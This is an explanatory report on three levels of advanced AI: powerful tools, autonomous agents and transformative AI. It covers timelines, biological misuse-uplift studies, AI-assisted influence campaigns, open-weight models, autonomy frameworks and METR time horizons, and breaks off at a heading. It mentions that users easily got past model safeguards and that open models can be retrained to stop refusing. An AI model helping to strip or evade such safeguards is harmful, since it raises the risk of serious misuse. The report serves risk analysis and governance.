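# Powerful Tools, Autonomous Agents and Transformative AI: Three Levels of AI Development and Why They Matter for Timelines and Regulation

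## The three levels and the terms needed to discuss them

"Advanced AI" is a loose name for artificial intelligence at or beyond the limits of what current systems can do. People who forecast it or write laws about it use the phrase for at least three things: powerful tools, which do hard work on request; autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision; and transformative AI, which changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

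People can give very different dates for advanced AI without disagreeing, because they may be predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right. The study comes from RAND, a US policy research organisation; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it. The definition people use can also affect the policies they recommend. The study mentions policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

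### What each level means

A powerful tool is an AI system that performs demanding tasks on request while a person decides what happens to the result. A lawyer asks for a draft contract, reads it, changes two clauses, and signs it or throws it away. Even if the system drafts better than she does, it is still a tool, because the draft has no effect until she acts on it. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, describes the ordinary case, in which you open the app, type a question, get an answer and close the app. She argues that as long as AI works like that, the questions worth asking are mostly about who is using the system and what for. She calls this a very reasonable starting point, since nearly all AI systems worked that way when she spoke.

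An autonomous agent plans and takes many actions towards a goal with little human involvement. An agent told to cut the law firm's costs by a tenth might read the invoices, write to suppliers and negotiate over their replies. The person who set the goal doesn't choose these steps, and sees a summary on Friday. The same underlying model can serve as a tool or as an agent, depending on the software around it and what that software permits, such as running code, spending money or writing to strangers. Toner expects strong commercial pressure towards such agents, and thinks the word "tool" will stop fitting once they are very autonomous and very general. For those who find talk of artificial minds too much, she compares them to a market or a bureaucracy. People don't pick up a bureaucracy and put it down again as they would a tool, and they can sensibly ask what it is optimising for without supposing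 that it has feelings.

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects, testing a model's abilities cannot by itself show whether the model qualifies. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He counted two transitions of that size in about 10,000 years. Coefficient Giving's short note *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses how large a change the term implies, and how far it may differ from ordinary talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". Karnofsky allowed that a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify, for instance by greatly speeding up a few important sciences.

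The three levels therefore describe different things. A powerful tool is defined by what it can do when asked, an autonomous agent by what it does between instructions, and transformative AI by its effect on the world. Drug discovery shows how these can differ. A model that proposes good candidate molecules when a chemist asks for them is a tool. A similar model that is given a disease to work on and access to the laboratory's ordering system is an agent. If medicine then advanced as far in ten years as it had in the previous hundred, and societies reorganised themselves around much longer lives, historians might well speak of a transformation, even if the chemists had only ever used AI as a tool.

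Each level also requires different evidence. An examiner can test a tool in an afternoon. Testing an agent requires longer tasks, realistic permissions and a record of when someone had to step in. Judging whether AI is transformative requires looking at economic output, wages and how people live, and the answer may be clear only in hindsight.

### A way of grouping definitions

This three-level scheme has no single author and no official standing. It sorts definitions that are already in use. Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four families, based on the form of the system, the technical route to it, its impact on society, and its particular dangerous or critical abilities. Sarma and colleagues use a three-part division that follows a single ability from its first appearance in a laboratory,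 through its use in real products, to its measurable effects on society. Their division overlaps with the three levels but doesn't match them, because tools and agents can each be unreleased or in wide use.

AGI is the term that most needs to be attributed to a source, because people use it at every level. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues treat this as a definition based on measurable task performance, while the Institute for Law & AI classes it as a definition based on societal impact. The definition also requires autonomy, so a reader could place it at any of the three levels with some justification.

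Other definitions are easier to place. *AGI*, a short briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists tests of $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world output. For its own purposes, it defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. The table sorts some of the definitions that METR and RAND collected. The placements in the right-hand column are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with one or two.

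| Definition | What it asks | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, common in expert surveys | Can the system carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person? | Powerful tool or autonomous agent; the wording leaves open who directs the work |
| AGI as cognitive equivalence | Does it match a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition? | Powerful tool |
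| AGI as autonomous goal-pursuit | Can it form and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the method? | Autonomous agent |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Is it highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work? | Any of the three, depending on the reader |
| AGI as economic growth | Does world output grow by 10 percent a year? | Transformative AI |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Does AI bring about a transition like the industrial revolution? | Transformative AI |

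### Other terms

Most of the systems discussed here use general-purpose models. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the model together with the software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. Narrow AI does one task, such as playing chess or ranking search results, or a few very similar ones.

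Developers make a general-purpose model by running a learning procedure over very large amounts of data, which adjusts the connections in a network until its outputs improve. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. One definition of a "frontier model" in the institute's collection sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold appeals to regulators because outsiders can observe the inputs to training more easily than a model's abilities. But Sarma and colleagues call it crude because the amount of compute does not determine what the resulting model can do.

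An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The most informative timelines give a probability for every date. F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the milestone has been reached by year t. It rises over time towards 1, or towards a lower value if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never be reached. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, when arrival by that year is as likely as arrival later or never. Somebody who gives 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2090 has a median of 2040, but a headline that reads "AGI by 2040" omits the 10 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and the 10 percent chance of arrival after 2090 or never.

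A single probability can mislead in the same way. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. That sets only a minimum for the probability by 2036, so the median date could be 2040 or 2140. Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. Karnofsky cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked researchers for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. For the 10 percent mark, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, a ten-year difference under the same definition.

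Two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control, come up constantly. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system to cause it, as when a criminal has a model write the messages for a fraud. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It requires no ill will, although the two categories can overlap. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that somebody designs or instructs a system to undermine human control. They class a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as a reliability problem, which belongs to neither category.

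The last term is jaggedness, the unevenness of AI abilities. People expect someone who can do hard mathematics to manage easy things too, but this inference fails with AI. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, describe systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Newer models do better on these tasks, but their abilities are still uneven.

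Average scores tend to conceal how much a model's abilities vary. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scored models on ten areas of cognition, and the best one they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 57 percent (Fortune, 2026). Sarma and colleagues point out that the profiles behind such totals are very uneven, with critical gaps in basic areas such as long-term memory. Anyone setting a single threshold therefore has to decide whether a system's best, typical or worst performance should count, and the same model can pass on one choice and fail on another.

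### Where the terms came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" arose at least twice. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, for AI that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel was editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same phrase. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls learning of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He and his co-editor had rejected "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a name for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds. According to IBM, Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", the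 specialised systems on which the field had made most of its progress. Both terms describe the machine, and AGI does so by comparing it with a person. In 2016 Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to avoid that comparison. His term left open whether a system had anything like human consciousness or emotions, and which human abilities it lacked. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that more scholars were using the term, and that the older ones implied that people should be concerned mostly about systems that were human-like or sufficiently general.

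### Where AI stands in December 2026

Powerful tools exist, and a large part of the world's population uses them. Autonomous agents also exist. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are not reliable enough to work unsupervised. Transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense has not arrived, because people's lives and work have not yet changed on the scale of the industrial revolution. However, AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, which is one way such a change might begin. Whether AGI is here depends on the definition.

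## Powerful tools and the risk of misuse

A system counts as a powerful tool in a particular use if a person sets the task, judges the output and takes the step that has consequences.

### Testing the definition

An ordinary chatbot easily counts as a tool as long as people read its answers, but they don't always. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves. A clerk who forwards forty chatbot answers a day without reading them still sends each one himself, but he no longer judges them. Although the software is the same, on a strict reading the chatbot is no longer a tool in his office.

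AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind model that designs new proteins, is a clearer example of a tool. A biologist asks it for a batch of designs and then has to make and test them, because AI-generated designs often don't work as intended. If an AI agent chose the next design and ran the next test, AlphaProteo would be one component of that agent, and the whole system would no longer be a tool.

A coding assistant that runs its own tests is harder to classify. A programmer asks it to fix a bug. The assistant edits a copy of the program, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, perhaps twenty times, before it shows her anything. She doesn't choose these steps or see the failed versions. The assistant is still a tool if the tests run in a sandbox (an enclosed environment that cannot affect anything outside) and she decides whether the change goes into the live program. One check is whether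 she could delete everything the assistant did and leave the world as it was. She can't if the assistant can put the change live by itself. Waiting for a person takes time, so companies have a reason to grant that permission, and many tools may become autonomous agents.

### The argument for worrying about misuse

The case for expecting AI to increase misuse has four premises.

1. Some people want to do serious harm.
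2. Many of them fail, or never try, because they lack the skill or the labour.
3. AI supplies some of that skill or labour.
4. Safeguards in AI systems, and defences outside them, do not make up the difference.

If all four hold, there will be more harm than there would have been without AI.

It is hard to dispute that AI tools make small-scale harms easier to commit. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook an AI copy of a voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Such copies can be used to impersonate a relative in trouble. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Both offences were possible before, but they took more skill. The dispute is about much larger harms, where would-be attackers lack rare skills that take years to acquire.

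None of the premises requires an AI system to act on its own or to be broadly competent. A system that only answers questions could satisfy all of them if its answers were good enough and a malicious person used it. Because AI abilities are jagged, a model could give expert help with one dangerous task and still be poor at much ordinary office work. Such a model would be dangerous, but it would not count as AGI under a definition that requires broad competence, autonomy or rapid economic growth. Misuse can therefore come before AGI on any of the usual definitions. Autonomy would make the problem worse, since an agent can carry out tasks as well as give advice.

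The argument also applies to people who already have expertise. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin describes governments that use AI for surveillance and persuasion until nobody can resist them, including a lasting totalitarian state built with "transformative tool AIs". A secret police force already knows how to read private letters but has always lacked the staff to read everyone's. AI could do that work while officials made every decision.

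### Uplift and total risk

To put a size on the harm, multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × p × D

N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The formula is an approximation. If the most skilled attackers succeed more often and do more damage, multiplying the averages underestimates the total, and calculating the damage from each group of attackers separately and adding the results is better.

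The total risk from a type of misuse, whatever its causes, is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the harm each success does. Misuse uplift is the difference AI makes to that total, with everything else held the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people a year attempt a certain bank fraud, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $5 million. The total risk is then an expected loss of $10 million a year.

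| Situation | N | p | D | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 1% | $5 million | $10 million |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 200 | 2% | $5 million | $20 million |
| AI also attracts 100 more people | 300 | 2% | $5 million | $30 million |
| The same, after banks improve their checks | 300 | 1% | $5 million | $15 million |
| Improved checks, no AI | 200 | 0.5% | $5 million | $5 million |

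An experiment that gave volunteers the task with and without AI would show that AI doubles the chance of success. It would understate AI's effect on total harm, which has tripled, because it would leave out the hundred newcomers. The better checks then cut the harm from $30 million to $15 million, but without AI the same checks would have cut it to $5 million. A report that fraud losses had halved would therefore be consistent with a finding that AI had tripled them.

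Suppose ten people a year attempt a much rarer crime that would do $10 trillion of damage, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI makes success five times as likely, the expected harm rises to $500 million a year, but the average wait for the first success is still about 20,000 years. A decade without a success would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the fivefold increase had happened. Because researchers who worry about the worst kinds of misuse cannot rely on counting incidents, they run experiments.

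### What the uplift studies found

Most of the experiments concern biology. Researchers can't legally or ethically ask people to make a biological weapon, so they give them harmless tasks that require similar skills.

The simplest tests examine the model without a human user. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, beat 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested multi-step computer work with biological software rather than questions, and the leading models again matched or exceeded experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a freely downloadable model, compared 13 freely downloadable models on practical questions about human pathogens. They scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, when 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. These results indicate that the models contain the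 knowledge, but not that a novice can get it out of them and use it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants evidently didn't get as much from the models as they could have, and more practised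 users might gain more. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

Novices did much worse in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus, in a harmless version, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The core sequence was completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it.

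This result doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Only nine participants finished in all, so the estimate is extremely imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other measures lean towards some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that was not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants also found that the models often gave wrong answers when asked to specify DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

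The gains were fourfold on computer-based tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold in laboratory work, which is roughly what one would expect if hands-on skill is harder to pass on than knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast. It also points to a group that both trials left out, experts in neighbouring fields, who may need AI only to fill a gap in their knowledge. Someone who already has laboratory skills but lacks the specialist knowledge could gain more than a beginner.

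Earlier studies mostly found little uplift, but they were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, including a 2024 trial with 30 experts and the model Claude 3 and a laboratory trial with eight people. Neither found significant uplift. A later trial measured uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These results suggest a rise, but the tasks and participants differed, so nobody can extrapolate from them to predict the next result.

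Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan concerning a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could already download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of his group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is fair for the 17 people who scored zero, since they could not have done worse with only the internet. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show whether Kimi helped the person who scored 56. His result matters most, because misuse requires only a few people to make substantial progress, and the median score of zero is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

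A common objection to all such findings is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects evidence that this barrier is getting lower, including systems that help non-experts design gene-editing experiments and others that link AI to smart glasses and robots so that it can advise during the work. The paper concedes that none of this evidence shows a weapon being made from start to finish. The two large trials also used models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. Uplift today is probably higher than those trials measured, but we can't tell from them how much higher.

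### What influence campaigns got out of ChatGPT

Covert influence campaigns have already used AI, so it is possible to look at what it did for the people running them.

Experiments suggest that AI-written propaganda can be very persuasive. In one with 8,221 participants, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, it shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for text from real covert campaigns. Yet only around 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. OpenAI published its first account of covert influence campaigns using its tools in May 2024. The operators had used them to produce comments in several languages, biographies for fake accounts and cartoons, and to fix code, according to LAist's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. OpenAI's own report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, rated five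 campaigns at 2 or below on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

The two campaigns OpenAI described on 8 October 2026 went further. In the Russian one, operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the campaign 5, the first it had rated at that level, on evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly, according to CNA's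 *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

AI played a modest part in this. WXXI News reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to make fake material. Local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for produced much of the research centre's output, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators' own accounts are also unreliable, since they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had no part in, CNA reports.

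The Iranian operators relied on AI more. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and write emails pitching them to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets and also produced batches of social media comments. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. The comments drew little engagement. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that misleading calculations in internal reports seem to have inflated the results.

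Across the two campaigns, reach depended much more on who passed the material on than on how much of it AI had written. The comments took little effort to produce, and almost nobody cared about them. The articles reached the readers of real publications, and the Peruvian scheme used schools, a newspaper and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. But Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the reporters that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because a few years ago an operation like theirs would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would print. AI made up for their lack of skill, which raises p in the formula. Nearly everything known about both campaigns comes from OpenAI, which sees what happens on its own service and has to infer the rest.

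### Capability, power and defence

Sceptics reasonably reply that a capable model doesn't by itself give a misuser power, and the evidence so far gives this some support. Capability is what a model can do in a test, while power is the ability to change things in the world, which also takes money, materials, access, patience and other people's cooperation. Someone with a perfect plan still has to buy equipment, and someone who posts a thousand fluent comments still needs people to read them. Defenders get the same technology. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. A company can use such a system to repair its code before a criminal finds the same flaws. Developers can also build refusals into their products. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the models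 refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

All of this lowers p but doesn't bring it to zero, and where D is very large, even a small p matters. The refusals also don't always work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. Several developers added further protections in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that a new model would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon.

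AI helps defenders as well as attackers, but how much it helps them depends on the harm. The prospects are better in software, where one repair can protect millions of machines. Even there, Bengio and colleagues note that hospitals and power companies need assurance that an AI security tool works before they adopt it, while attackers can use tools without that assurance. They also consider it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of cyberattacks, because attacks were rising for other reasons and detection was improving. AI helps defenders much less in biology, where the defences are mostly physical: vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. AI may help to design a vaccine in days, but factories must still make it and nurses must still inject it. There is hardly any defence against fake intimate images once they have been shared, because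 they do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, and whoever has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and people can then run these open-weight models on their own machines.

This weakens several defences. OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian accounts because the operators worked on its servers, and it could describe their schemes because they had typed their internal reports into ChatGPT. Linvill said the Russians' taste for shortcuts had helped to get them caught. If the operators had used a downloaded model, there would have been no account to close and no company with a record of what they wrote. A developer also cannot take a model back once people have copies.

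A user with some skill can also retrain an open model on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Even without such retraining, many models refuse too few. Reflection AI gave the same 13 models high-risk biological requests that they should refuse. As released, Beam refused 64.6 percent, the best model 77.1 percent, and ten of the others 35.9 percent or fewer. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this resisted such retraining ten times more effectively than protections added afterwards, but it can also make the model less useful to honest biologists. Specialised biological tools are even less protected, with a survey of 375 finding that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

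Openness lets researchers inspect a model and find its faults, hospitals keep patients' records on their own computers, and people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to their own language. Those who want to keep these benefits often judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Reflection AI used this reasoning for Beam and found that it added no material biological risk beyond that of the open models already available.

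This is reasonable for a single release, but it can go wrong over a series of releases because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percent over the previous one, and everyone agrees that this is too little to matter. After 15 releases, the chance has doubled. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with only the internet, would reveal the increase, but the Beam trial did not include that comparison.

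Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can protect people. Using evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and found that the gap had narrowed. If that holds, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its new model and withholds the model gives the world less than a year to repair software, tighten the checks on DNA orders or prepare in other ways.

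## Autonomous agents: what makes a system one, and how autonomy is measured

When a person uses a tool, the person takes the steps that have consequences, whereas an agent takes at least some of those steps itself. People disagree about how many a system must take to count as an agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and use of software. An expenses program that reads a receipt and then runs the same twelve steps every time meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because a programmer chose the steps.

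The vagueness also affects users. In one study that Lassiter and Bent cite, people hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

### Ability, permission and goals

"Autonomous" can refer to an ability to act alone, permission to act alone, or the pursuit of a goal over many steps. For example, a landlord might use an AI assistant to deal with a leak that a tenant reports. The assistant has the ability if it could find a plumber, agree on a price and book the visit without help. It has permission if its settings let it book before the landlord has seen the price. It pursues a goal if it looks for another plumber when the first one cancels, instead of stopping once it has sent the booking.

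A system can have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat is allowed to run a boiler unsupervised for years, but it can do almost nothing else and makes no plans. A strong model that must ask before it sends each email is able to work alone but isn't allowed to. A model with no access to email or money can plan a ten-week renovation, but somebody else has to carry out the plan.

Researchers use "autonomy" for different properties, so their findings can be hard to compare. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. This is closest to permission, whereas most benchmarks measure ability. The paper reserves "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the software the agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised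 in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

### One task at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

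1. The user is an operator. She plans the work and searches for reports herself, and the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when she asks, and completes her code. It does nothing that she has not requested or approved.
2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which she edits, and they divide the work. It might read and summarise reports while she analyses the data. She can see its progress and take over any part of its work.
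3. The user is a consultant. The agent now does the planning and the research, and it asks her which areas to explore further and whether its references look reliable. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she can't take over the work.
4. The user is an approver. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts her only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires her consent. Before writing the report it proposes a format, and she says yes or no.
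5. The user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, and works around any obstacle it meets. She can read a log of what it does, and her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Because the model, its software and the request stay the same, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require a very capable model to consult the user before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, in contrast, ties higher levels of autonomy more closely to capability.

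The claim holds for the permissions a developer sets, but not for everything that happens afterwards. A level-4 agent needs the ability to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to require approval. And if the user approves every request without reading it, the agent is effectively operating at level 5. Feng and colleagues list both problems among their open questions. They also point out that a test can exaggerate the difference between levels. For example, a level-5 agent might pass a test of whether it can earn money by itself, while a level-4 agent fails because nobody clicked "approve". The level-4 agent is hardly any safer if one click is all it needs.

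They therefore propose an "assisted evaluation". An examiner first runs the agent alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the examiner runs it again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs to do so determines its level. This is more informative than a pass or fail, but it mixes up two properties that the framework was meant to separate. An agent may need help because it can't do the work or because its software makes it stop and ask, and the test assigns the same level in both cases.

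### Scoring capability and permission separately

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, avoid this problem in *Separating Capability from Permission* by giving each system two scores. The scheme is meant for managers who have to approve AI projects. One score, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can do, and the other, from A1 to A5, describes what the company allows it to do.

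| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out a single, limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Make recommendations, which people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use software to complete a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or some other protection |
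| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended series of tasks from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

The reviewers score capability first, and that score limits the permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then assess the risk and, if it is too high, lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

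Two of the company's systems show how this works. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its components are each rated C3, but the whole system is rated C4 because together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair. The company allows it only A3, because a bad repair could corrupt other data downstream. The second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but is allowed only A2, which means it can only give advice, because nobody can undo the mistake if an engineer installs equipment of the wrong size down a well.

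Both ratings come from the company that invented the scheme. The paper shows that reviewers can apply the two scores, but it doesn't compare accident rates with and without the scheme, so it doesn't establish whether using it prevents harm. The ceiling also works only if a company using the scheme enforces it. A careless manager could still give a C2 system access to the live database, so a permission score higher than the capability score is probably the most important combination to look for.

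### How METR measures the length of tasks

A company can look up an agent's permissions in its settings, but the agent's ability has to be tested. The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR calculates it in four steps.

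1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. A program scores the attempts, and staff check suspicious ones for cheating.
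3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t/h)))

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

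The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of four to one, so b × log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If b is 0.6, log₂(h/t) is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or about a fifth as long. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about two hours.

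| Length of task | Predicted success, if h is 10 hours and b is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 2 hours | 80% |

Real models show similar ratios. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 5.5. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon much more. If the curve in the example held to 99 percent, the ten-hour horizon would shrink to three minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

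### What the latest values are

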